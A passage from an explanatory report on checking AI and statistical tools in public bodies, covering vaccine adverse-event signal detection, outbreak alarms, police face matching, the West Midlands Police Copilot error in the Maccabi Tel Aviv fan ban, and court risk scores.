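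A monthly sample of 50 summaries is enough to detect a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If four of the 50 were faulty, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. After a year, the office would have read 600 and could estimate a rate of about 9% to within two or three percentage points, as long as the model had not changed. The office can use sampling to decide whether to keep using the tool, but sampling does little for someone whose faulty summary is among the 950 left unchecked each month.

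When a decision, such as refusing asylum or removing a child from home, could do grave or irreversible harm, the person making it should read the file before the summary. This takes the full reading time, and Relins and Birks's argument that checking means redoing the work applies almost entirely. The summary can still save some time afterwards, for example by helping the decision-maker find a passage again or return to the case after a few weeks.

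The office also has to decide which cases are serious without relying on the summaries. Mr Doyle's supervisor would not have asked for his full file, because the summary made his case look routine. If a tool understated women's illnesses, as Gemma did, a rule that sent only serious-looking cases for a full reading would send too few women's files. A rule based on the type of decision avoids this. For example, the office could require a full reading for every asylum refusal and for every decision to postpone a visit to someone who depends on another person for medication. Social workers would record that dependence on a form when they visit.

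## Finding and investigating safety signals in health data

A single patient's record can rarely show that a medicine or vaccine caused an illness, because people also fall ill without it. Health agencies therefore collect reports from many patients and look for illnesses that come up unusually often. In the United States, anyone can report an illness after a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which began in 1990, without having to show that the vaccine caused it. *Cut Off at The Evidence Pass*, by Caplan and Reiss, describes a report of the death of a girl who fell into a well 49 days after a vaccination.

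Agencies accept such reports because clinical trials are too small to reveal very rare side effects. About one in 500,000 people developed blood clots after receiving the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine, according to a vaccine scientist quoted in KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*. A trial would have had to vaccinate about 1.5 million people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

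There are too many reports for staff to study closely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, vaccines, cosmetics and many other products, said in March 2026 that it handled about 6 million reports a year. Spending one minute on each would take 100,000 hours a year.

### From a report to a cause

An investigation that begins with such reports has six steps.

| Step | What investigators do | What software can contribute |
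|---|---|---|
| Detection | Look for an illness that people report unusually often after using a product | Screening every combination of product and illness |
| Case definition | Write down which symptoms, test results and dates count as a case | Little, though it can apply the definition later |
| Verification | Obtain medical records and remove duplicates and mistaken diagnoses | Matching duplicates and extracting dates and test results |
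| Comparison | Estimate how many cases would have occurred without the product | The arithmetic, once someone has chosen a suitable background rate |
| Causal assessment | Look for other explanations and judge how likely they are | Finding relevant passages in the records |
| Action | Change a warning label, restrict the product or leave it alone | Drafting |

Agencies rely on software most for detecting safety signals, which are patterns in adverse-event reports that might mean a product causes harm. In its 2024 list of AI projects, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, says a machine-learning system that looks for excess safety signals is already in operation. It says a tool to support the analysis of adverse-event reports is still in development.

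### The proportional reporting ratio

One of the simplest ways to detect a signal is to ask whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a product:

proportional reporting ratio = share of the product's reports that mention the illness ÷ share of all other products' reports that mention it

Suppose an agency has 1,000 reports on product A, of which 20 mention a certain heart problem, and 20,000 reports on other products, of which 100 mention it. The problem appears in 2% of the reports on product A and 0.5% of the reports on other products, so the ratio is 4. Many analysts consider a ratio of 2 or more worth a closer look if it is based on at least a few reports.

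The calculation includes only people who sent in a report. It leaves out how many people took A and how many of them stayed well, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that people who took A were four times as likely to develop the heart problem.

Now suppose a television programme links A to the heart problem, and 40 people who had not thought of reporting it do so. The ratio becomes

(60 ÷ 1,040) ÷ (100 ÷ 20,000) = 11.5

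The publicity makes the signal look both stronger and more certain, although nobody's risk has changed. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2.5 to 6.4 before the programme and runs from about 8.4 to 15.8 afterwards. An analyst could not detect this distortion from the interval, because it allows only for chance and not for the effect of publicity on reporting.

Publicity distorts the ratio by drawing attention to one product or one illness. A general increase in reporting would not distort it. If people sent in twice as many reports of every illness after every product, the ratio would still be 4.

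The ratio can also hide a real problem. Suppose the agency adds product B, which has 4,000 reports, 400 of them about the same heart problem. The share among products other than A rises from 0.5% to 2.1%, and A's ratio falls from 4 to just under 1. Analysts call this masking. One remedy is to recalculate A's ratio with B left out of the comparison.

Masking is at the centre of a dispute over Covid-19 vaccines. *Senate Report* (Lucas, 2026) describes an interim report by a Senate subcommittee under the Republican Ron Johnson, which alleges that health officials ignored warnings from Ana Szarfman, an FDA scientist. She had adjusted the analysis for masking and found dozens of statistically significant signals. If that account is right, officials had dozens of signals to investigate, which is serious, but the signals alone do not prove that the vaccines had dozens of side effects.

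The two American agencies that run VAERS were supposed to use different methods for Covid-19 vaccines. *Wiseman Testimony*, a critical statement to a Senate committee, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was to calculate proportional reporting ratios and the FDA was to use an empirical Bayesian method. Empirical Bayesian methods pull a ratio towards 1 when it depends on few reports. In a simplified version, the analyst adds one to both the actual and the expected number of reports. Two reports against an expected 0.2 give a ratio of 10, which the adjustment reduces to 2.5. With 200 reports against an expected 20, the ratio is also 10 but falls only to 9.6. The adjustment reduces false signals based on a few reports, but it offers little protection against those caused by publicity, which produces many reports.

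### Comparing reports with an expected number of cases

To find out whether the heart problem is more common after product A, investigators need to know how many cases would have occurred anyway. Suppose 10 million people took A, the problem normally affects 2 in 100,000 people a year, and investigators count cases that begin within six weeks. Even if A is harmless, they should expect

10,000,000 × (2 ÷ 100,000) × (42 ÷ 365) = 23 cases

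They then check the 60 reports. Nine are duplicates, 14 don't meet the case definition, and in 13 the illness began before the person took A or after the six weeks. That leaves 24 confirmed cases, almost exactly the expected number, so the signal now looks like coincidence despite its ratio of 11.5.

But it could still be real. If only half of the people who developed the problem reported it, there were 48 cases, about twice the expected number. Investigators can't tell from the reports whether it is real, but they can use hospital or insurance records to compare people who took A with similar people who didn't. Those records include the illness whether or not anyone suspected A of causing it.

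Software could do much of the sorting in this example, but a reviewer should read the 36 reports it rejected as well as the 24 it accepted. Each wrongly rejected case would lower the ratio of observed to expected cases by about 4%, and reading 36 reports is a small job.

### Judging whether a vaccine caused a death

On 28 November 2025, Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, sent a memo to his staff. He wrote that Covid-19 vaccines had caused at least 10 of 96 child deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024, and that the real number was higher. A week later, the centre's safety scientists completed a 73-page review of the 96 deaths. *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, compares the two documents.

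The scientists read the available medical records, autopsy reports and death certificates, and consulted a children's heart specialist about every cardiac case. They then used an international scale to classify how likely the vaccine was to have caused each death.

| Classification | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable: another explanation is unlikely, but possible | 2 |
| Possible: the timing fits, but so does another explanation | 5 |
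| Unlikely | 62 |
| Unassessable | 27 |

The BioSpace article *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* lists seven deaths as possibly caused by vaccination and two as probably caused by it. CIDRAP's figures add up to 96, so BioSpace may have counted the probable deaths twice.

One of the probable cases was a seven-year-old boy who fell ill 12 days after his first dose and died two days later. The autopsy found myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that is a known side effect of the vaccine. Laboratory tests found none of the viruses the CDC looked for. In one of the possible cases, a 13-year-old girl also had an inflamed heart, but the CDC found parvovirus B19, which can cause fatal myocarditis on its own.

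The evidence that separated these cases came from tissue tests, so software that read only the original VAERS reports could not have told them apart. Even with the tests, the agencies disagreed about the other probable death. The CDC attributed it to a bacterial infection, but the FDA's reviewers thought the bacteria might have grown after the boy died. An LLM could have gathered the records and pointed out this disagreement, but a person still had to decide which explanation was stronger and take responsibility for that decision.

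The review does not support Prasad's figure, since even the probable and possible deaths together come to seven. The true number could be higher, because the reviewers could not assess 27 deaths. They recommended a prominent warning on the label and no change to who should receive the vaccine. They said they had not weighed the vaccine's benefits against its risks, which anyone deciding whether children should have it would need to do.

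### The US tool for analysing vaccine reports

HHS has been developing an LLM tool for VAERS since December 2023. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an entry in the 2024 list of AI projects, describes an FDA tool that would run one-off queries for reviewers and produce customised results. The 2025 list gave a broader purpose, to find patterns in the reports and generate hypotheses about the harmful effects of vaccines, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a February 2026 article first published by Wired.

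An LLM's database queries need a different kind of review from its suggestions about possible harms. Suppose a scientist asks how many men under 30 reported chest pain within a week of a second dose, and the LLM turns the question into a database query. The scientist can check the age limit and dates in the query and run it again. If the LLM instead suggests that a vaccine is harming people with diabetes, the scientist would have to do most of an investigation to find out whether that is true.

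In 2024, HHS classified the tool as affecting neither safety nor people's rights. That is defensible for a query tool whose users check the queries, but harder to defend for a tool that suggests possible harms, because an official could use an untested hypothesis to justify a warning or restrict a vaccine. Relins and Birks make a similar argument about police summaries, where the stakes depend on what someone later does with the output.

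The experts Mother Jones quotes disagree more about what officials might do with the technology than about the technology itself. Paul Offit, a paediatrician and former CDC adviser, points out that VAERS has no control group and can only suggest hypotheses. Leslie Lenert, who founded the CDC's centre for public health informatics, is not surprised that HHS wants an LLM, since government scientists have used older language-processing software on VAERS for years. But he notes that VAERS doesn't record how many people received each vaccine, that LLMs can invent convincing claims, and that some people at the FDA already treat the reports as more than exploratory. Critics also fear that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing opponent of vaccines, could use the tool's output to support his views.

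Jesse Goodman, an infectious-disease physician, thinks an LLM could find safety problems that nobody has noticed, but expects many false alerts that skilled staff would have to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool examines 10,000 combinations of vaccine and symptom, of which 50 are real side effects. If it detects 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 538 signals, of which 7% are real. If a first look at each signal took two days, checking them all would take one person nearly five years of full-time work. Goodman worries that the CDC may not have the people to do this after deep staffing cuts.

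Before using the tool, HHS could test how many side effects it misses. It could run the tool on old reports from just before scientists recognised a side effect, such as the Johnson & Johnson vaccine clots, and record whether and when the tool flagged it. The test should also include side effects that experts suspected but later ruled out, to measure false alerts. The famous cases may be in the LLM's training data, so the test would need some obscure ones.

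The 2025 list, the latest on HHS's website, described the tool as not yet deployed. On 8 October 2026, HHS (2026) announced a set of actions on vaccine injuries. In covering the announcement, The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* mentions a CDC project to update VAERS but not the LLM, so the tool may still be in development. The LLM tool is separate from the FDA's new public database of adverse-event reports, which Fox News' *FDA launches new AI-powered system to track drug and vaccine side effects* describes as backed by AI. The FDA's announcement describes a searchable dashboard but doesn't explain what the AI does.

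The October measures could change the data that any such tool analyses. HHS proposes to pay doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries, which it says will encourage them to report. More reports from doctors could make VAERS more complete and add better medical detail. But if doctors mainly report illnesses that are in the news, those ratios will rise just as product A's did. The FDA also publishes the reports in its database in real time instead of quarterly, so a cluster of reports could lead sooner to a news story, and the story to further reports. An analyst would at least need to know when payments began and compare the ratios before and after.

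### Weighing earlier outbreak warnings against false alarms

Health agencies also screen records for outbreaks. A warning is useful only if it comes before staff would have noticed the outbreak themselves, so an evaluation needs to measure how much earlier the system detects outbreaks, as well as the share it detects (its sensitivity) and the number of false alarms.

Improving one of these measures tends to worsen another. Suppose an agency counts cases of one type of food poisoning in 150 districts, each with an average of four cases a week. An outbreak then raises the average in one district to ten. The agency can set the software to raise an alarm at nine cases or at eleven. If the counts vary only by chance around those averages, the results would be as follows.

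| | Alarm at 9 cases | Alarm at 11 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detected in its first week | 67% | 42% |
| Outbreak detected within two weeks | 89% | 66% |
| Average wait for an alarm | 1.5 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| False alarms per week, all districts | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The lower threshold detects outbreaks about six days earlier on average but produces nearly three more false alarms every week. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a disease that kills people quickly, but not for a mild stomach bug if the same two officers have to investigate every alarm. A developer who reports only the sensitivity or only the days gained leaves out the extra false alarms.

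A test on past data can easily make the software look better than it is. Case records may take a week or more to reach the agency, so a fair test has to use only the records that had arrived by each day being replayed. Evaluators should measure the time gained from the software's alarm to the date when staff noticed the outbreak. If a hospital doctor rang the agency before the alarm, the software saved no time. If evaluators count only the outbreaks that staff already knew about, sensitivity will look too high, because the total leaves out outbreaks that neither people nor software noticed. Genetic sequencing of stored samples can reveal some of these by showing that apparently unrelated patients had nearly identical bacteria.

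Investigators still have to find the source after an alarm. Software might show that most patients mentioned the same restaurant, but if the restaurant is popular, many healthy people will have eaten there too. Investigators need to ask people who did not fall ill where they ate, and may need to test the food.

### Labelling what went wrong in maternity care

After a serious incident in a hospital, investigators also look for causes in how people worked, such as poor communication between teams or unclear guidance. *I-SIRch* (Singh, Cosma and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrow model for labelling such factors in English reports on maternity care. The reports came from HSSIB's predecessor and covered cases such as stillbirths, brain injuries and deaths of mothers.

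The software first selects sentences that contain a negative statement, a physical characteristic or the name of a medicine. The model then labels them using a list of factors that safety investigators drew up, and a person checks the labels. The researchers retrain the model on the corrections. The software can miss relevant sentences in the first step, before anyone reviews them. For example, "Two midwives were covering three wards" describes a staffing problem without a negative word, so the software might leave it out.

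Singh and colleagues trained the model on 818 sentences from 76 reports. Three experts agreed on about 80% of labels in a sample of 20 of these reports. After training the model on 15 more reports, the researchers tested it on 1,960 sentences from 97 new ones and reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90. They describe this as finding the right factors in 90% of sentences, but balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Specificity is likely to be close to 1 because most factors on the list don't apply to any given sentence. If so, recall would be only about 0.80, meaning the model missed about one factor in five.

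The test was non-blind, which may have raised the score, as it seems to have done for CAT. In a separate test on artificial sentences that resembled the training data, the detailed results show an average recall of 0.60. The paper's text gives a recall of 0.93 for the same test, with a precision of 0.87 and an F-score of 0.96. An F1 score can't be higher than both precision and recall, so the text must contain a mistake. The model got 686 of the 970 labels right, or 71%, which is closer to the detailed results. Retraining it on the real test reports raised average recall on the artificial sentences to 0.66, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

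The project aimed to learn more about incidents involving Black mothers, who were nearly four times as likely as white mothers to die during pregnancy or childbirth in the UK, according to a parliamentary report that the researchers cite. But the researchers knew the mothers' ethnicity only for the first 76 reports, which people had labelled. Among these, a communication problem appeared in all seven reports on Black mothers and in 75% of the 52 on White British mothers. If the true rate were 75% for both groups, there would still be about a 13% chance of finding a communication problem in all seven.

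The groups had also suffered different incidents. Four of the seven reports on Black mothers concerned the mother's death, whereas 30 of the 52 on White British mothers concerned babies who needed cooling treatment, which doctors use to limit brain injury. A difference in the labels could come from the type of incident, the care the mothers received or what investigators chose to write down. The set includes no births that went well, so it cannot show whether communication was worse when things went wrong. Investigators can use the labels to find similar cases to compare, but not to identify the cause.

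Many NHS staff want to analyse groups of incidents for common themes, but most have no training, according to HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. One interviewee estimated that nine in ten people on HSSIB's courses had never learned to carry out a thematic review. Few had an expert to help them, and official guidance consisted mainly of tips. The findings come from interviews with 18 HSSIB staff, who teach and meet hospital investigators, so they are informed impressions rather than survey results.

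HSSIB also found that inexperienced investigators tend to sort problems into separate "buckets", such as equipment or staffing, without working out how one led to another. A labelling model could sort problems faster, but its labels would not show, for example, that a midwife missed a test result because she was covering two wards while the computer system was down. Staff with no training in thematic analysis would be less likely to notice that this connection was missing.

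## Searching evidence and intelligence in police work

Police officers often begin with a signal that might mean nothing, such as a phone number that keeps appearing or a face that resembles one on a security camera. Forces use AI to look for such signals in collections of data too large for a team to go through by hand. Software translates and searches the contents of phones, finds clips of a particular van in weeks of video, links records that seem to be about the same person, compares faces with stored photographs and summarises intelligence reports.

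The importance of an error depends on how officers use the output. If software finds a message in which a suspect arranges a meeting, a detective can treat it as a lead, read the message and request phone-location records. The message and records then serve as the evidence. But if an LLM writes that a suspect has a history of violence and the detective copies this into a report without checking it, the case depends on the LLM's claim.

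### Translating and searching phones

In an investigation into cash-machine crime, Bedfordshire Police used AI to translate and search Romanian data from suspects' phones. Without such a tool, a translator has to read everything before a detective can tell what is relevant. If the phones held 60,000 messages, a translator reading 200 an hour would need 300 hours to read them all. If the detective instead used a rough machine translation to choose 150 messages, the translator could check those properly in about a day.

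The translator would probably catch a mistranslation among the 150 messages the search found, but would not see the ones it missed. A search for "bancomat", the Romanian for cash machine, would miss a gang that always wrote "cutia", the box. Software that searches by meaning might find those messages, but it could also miss one that helps the suspect, such as a text telling his mother he was on his way to her flat that evening. Investigators in England and Wales have to follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as towards one, so they need to search for both kinds of evidence.

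The translator could also read a random sample of 500 messages that the search left out. Even if none were relevant, the rest could plausibly include about 360 relevant messages. One investigation is not enough to show how often such software misses relevant messages, but a police force could find out by running it on old phones whose messages translators have already read in full.

Officers also need to know enough to recognise when a result may be wrong. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* describes a report by Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, who argues that officers become experts partly by trawling through evidence and learning, for example, the language of drug dealing. If AI takes over that work, new officers may never learn to spot a wrong answer. She suggests they keep doing some of that work by hand.

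### Flags on police staff

In 2026, the Metropolitan Police used software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to look for unusual patterns in staff data such as sickness, absence and overtime records. This could help a force notice misconduct that no single manager would see, such as an officer claiming overtime from one unit while on sick leave from another.

A flag of this kind is a lead, and supervisors have to find out what explains it. An officer with frequent absences might be having cancer treatment, caring for a parent or lying about being ill, or someone might have entered the dates wrongly. If supervisors suspect misconduct, investigators gather evidence and decide whether the officer has a case to answer, and a misconduct meeting or hearing then decides whether the allegation is proven. When a force announces how many officers its software has flagged, or how many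 it is investigating, those totals may include officers who did nothing wrong.

To judge the software, the force would need to publish how many flags led to proven misconduct, how many had an innocent explanation and how many were still open. It would also need to check a random sample of staff whom the software did not flag, because some misconduct does not show up in a rota.

The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected to the use of the technology to monitor staff, LBC reports. Palantir and the Mayor of London have settled a legal dispute over the award of a contract.

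### Face matching as a ranked list

A face-matching system turns a photograph into a list of numbers that represent the face. It compares these with the numbers for every photograph in a database, gives each pair a similarity score and lists the closest matches. The operator can set a minimum score for the list. The software can rank the stored faces even if the person in the photograph is not in the database, so the top candidate may simply be the stored person who looks most like them.

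Testers measure this risk with the false positive identification rate. They search for people they know are not in the database and record how often the system returns at least one candidate above the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that forces used to search the Police National Database, and the results became public in December 2025. At a low threshold, the rates differed greatly between groups.

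| Person searched for | False positive identification rate | Searches in 10,000 that wrongly return someone |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

Raising the threshold reduces these errors but produces fewer leads. When police leaders raised it, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and they reversed the change after forces complained. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, so the forces had some grounds for complaint, but at the lower threshold false leads disproportionately affected Black and Asian people. The Home Office said it had bought replacement software, which testers found could run without significant differences between groups. The figures in the table should therefore not be applied to the new system.

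The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, though a few accurate systems showed no detectable difference when searching a database. A police force therefore needs test results for its own software at the match threshold it uses.

Officers are supposed to confirm a match before acting on it. This safeguard failed in Detroit in the case of Robert Williams. After someone stole watches from a shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police ran a face from the security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The police analyst's report included a warning that the match was only a lead, not grounds for arrest.

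A detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up repeated the software's comparison and didn't provide a second piece of evidence. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone who knew the thief only from the video was likely to choose him too. A useful check would have relied on something other than his face. Williams later found a video he had posted from his car on his way home from work around the time of the theft. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a line-up held straight after a match without other evidence.

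### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Maccabi's supporters could not attend because the city council's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had decided three weeks earlier that the club should receive no tickets. The group, which brings together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at sports grounds, had relied mainly on West Midlands Police in making that decision.

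The force had reason to worry. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise policing, it had intelligence of calls among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. It had still planned for away fans to come, but changed its mind after a video meeting on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who took notes turned them into an email and threw the originals away.

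The force described the risks to the SAG on 7 October. The SAG's chair then asked for a clearer rationale, and a commander replied by letter on 10 October. The committee found that some of the letter's questionable claims about Amsterdam came from an AI search. The SAG decided on the ban on 16 October. After strong public criticism, including from the prime minister, it met again on 24 October to reconsider. For that meeting the force wrote a longer report, which mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023.

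No such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke (2026) listed the supposed match among eight inaccuracies in the report in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. He was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who inspects police forces in England and Wales.

| What the force wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham | There was no such match |
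| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
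| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on a driver, and other vehicles were damaged |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

An employee told Cooke's inspectors that the reference to the West Ham match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The committee also saw confidential evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, but it did not identify all of them publicly. People also made mistakes. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was an assumption. Dutch police told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a different match, in Paris.

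The seven errors about Amsterdam all made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment. That may explain why nobody questioned the AI's contribution, which supported a case the officers were already making.

The ban would probably have happened without Copilot, because the invented match first appeared in the report written after the SAG's decision at its meeting on 16 October. The force did not repeat the errors from its letter at that meeting, but Cooke thought they would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group used the later report when it reconsidered, so AI output helped the force defend the ban.

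### Who could have stopped it

The person who ran the search could have checked for the match in a list of fixtures. West Ham were not in the competition named in the report that season. Copilot's answer gave a date, an opponent and a tournament, so it would have looked like text copied from a sports website. The force had not authorised the tool. It was still considering whether to allow AI, according to a speech in Parliament published in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*. The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban* reports that an ethics panel had questioned weeks earlier whether the force should use AI at all. An employee using an unauthorised tool would have had little reason to mark which sentences came from it.

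The force's intelligence staff could have caught the error next, since checking information is their job. But some of the report's material never went through them, and Cooke found that the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

Senior officers then approved the report. They could have asked for a source for each claim, or compared the account of Amsterdam with the official Dutch reports, which the force already had. Cooke found that people inside the force should have challenged the recommendation more. Approval by several people added little protection, because each could assume that someone below had checked it.

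The SAG's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and members could also have checked the main claims themselves because the events in Amsterdam were on public record. The Home Affairs Committee found that members did not challenge the police enough and were poorly equipped to do so. They also faced an unusually large and senior group of officers, and Cooke thought the force had argued so strongly that members had little choice but to agree.

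The job of the elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, includes holding the chief constable to account. He received briefings and documents after the ban, and raised no concerns about the evidence in his November letter to MPs. On 1 December he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the force's account, yet said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. The committee thought he had put defending the chief constable ahead of scrutinising him.

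Guildford had two opportunities to correct the record in Parliament. When MPs asked him on 1 December whether the West Ham match came from AI, he denied it and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026, he said that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. By then, others in the force knew about the use of Copilot, but nobody had told him. He corrected his evidence in a letter six days later, after learning of the AI use during the force's work for the inspectors. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He could have asked to see the search result before his second appearance.

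The errors came to light because people outside the force questioned those with direct knowledge. A journalist asked the Dutch police about the report's claims, and the inspectors interviewed the employee who explained the search. The claims had already been through several layers of human review, but no one had traced them to their source.

### Investigations into officers' use of AI

Guildford retired in January 2026. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that the force's temporary suspension of Copilot was still in place in March.

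The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, announced on 26 August that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It found indications that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, which can lead to dismissal. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations against Guildford and the senior officer who led work on the report include failing to ensure that the report was accurate.

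These are allegations, and the IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. In its statement, the IOPC said the 24 October report underpinned the ban. But the SAG had first imposed the ban eight days earlier, so the report can only have underpinned the decision to keep it.

A second case involves more serious allegations. In June 2026, Derbyshire Police said it had begun a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidence in several cases. The force had removed the officer from frontline duties but had not arrested anyone, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts that the alleged conduct might have affected, as V2 Radio's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using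 AI to 'create evidence'* (2026) reports.

The IOPC is also investigating a Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct, after the force referred the matter on 23 June (IOPC, 2026). The detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions, and entered sensitive case data into it. The IOPC does not say whether this is the officer in the criminal investigation. Neither inquiry has established that the allegations are true.

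If the detective did use AI to justify decisions, checking the text for factual errors would not be enough. Detectives record their reasons for a decision so that a supervisor or court can examine them later. An LLM can write a sensible reason for a decision that the detective made on other grounds or did not think about at all, and a supervisor reading the record would have no way to tell.

Derbyshire police authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. This condition leaves little police work for Copilot to summarise, so officers may be tempted to ignore it. In October 2026, the IOPC warned police chiefs that staff could commit misconduct without realising it if rules on AI were unclear or out of date (IOPC, 2026). It wants forces to base procedures on daily work and train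 people to apply them.

The inspectorate's final report on the football case recommends that chief constables introduce robust quality checks on intelligence and risk assessments that staff prepare with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The report also says that members of safety groups should declare when they have used AI, and that a person should always verify the output. A declaration would have alerted the SAG to the problem, but "verify" needs a definition. If the force had required a source beside every factual claim, the claim about the West Ham match would have had either a blank space or a link to an AI answer beside it.

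### PoliceAI and independent testing

In January 2026, the UK government announced PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, with £115 million over three years to develop, test and spread AI tools across forces in England and Wales. The centre launched in June. Officials want to move from isolated pilots to lasting change across the whole system, according to Civil Service World's *Realising the opportunities of AI in justice, policing and security* (2026).

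A national centre could spare each force from testing the same product separately. But a body responsible for spreading AI tools has an interest in finding that they work, so its own tests are not independent. The National Physical Laboratory has independently tested face matching, but comparable public results are hard to find for tools that translate phone contents, search evidence or summarise intelligence. This gap supports Relins and Birks's call for a pause on general-purpose models.

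Police forces largely regulate their own use of AI. LBC reports that Ahmad credits the Metropolitan Police with substantial internal rules on AI, but points out that the force can change them whenever it likes and that outside bodies can mostly only advise. She wants new laws and an independent regulator. Such a regulator could require forces to publish how much relevant evidence each tool missed in tests and how many of its leads were wrong.

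## Risk scores in court and whether they improve judges' decisions

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person until their case ends, and on what terms. The judge weighs the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit another crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Because the judge cannot check in advance what the person will do, many courts provide a risk score.

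One of the best-known risk scores is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a narrow model that uses nine factors drawn from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It does not use race or gender. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula, reflecting local policy, turns these ratings into a recommendation to release the defendant on a signed promise or to require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court to go free.

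Most scores in use are about this simple. In their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning to predict crime. They separate three questions: whether scores predict what defendants do, whether they predict it better than judges, and whether judges make better decisions when they see the scores. A score could predict better than any judge and still have no effect on decisions if judges ignore it.

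### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure how well risk scores predict reoffending with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of reoffenders a score would flag against the share of other people it would wrongly flag, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. Random scores would have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores 1.

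Six scores used before trial, including the PSA, had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 in the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. For nine scores used in sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75, so small samples probably explain some of the extreme results.

A risk score with an AUC of 0.70 is useful but makes many errors. Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and a court flags the 250 with the highest scores. If the scores of reoffenders and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width, about 110 of the flagged people would reoffend and 140 would not. Flagging 250 people at random would include only about 63 reoffenders.

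The AUC does not depend on where the court sets the cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing scores. The court still has to choose a cut-off, and the choice depends on how bad it considers a needless detention compared with a crime that detention would have prevented. The AUC also measures only how well a score ranks people, so a score can have a high AUC and still put a group's risk at 50% when 25% of them reoffend. Few studies check for this kind of error.

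Most studies count someone as a reoffender if police arrest them again or a court convicts them. Many crimes go unreported, and someone who lives in a heavily policed area is more likely to be caught. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because they depend much less on how many officers patrol an area.

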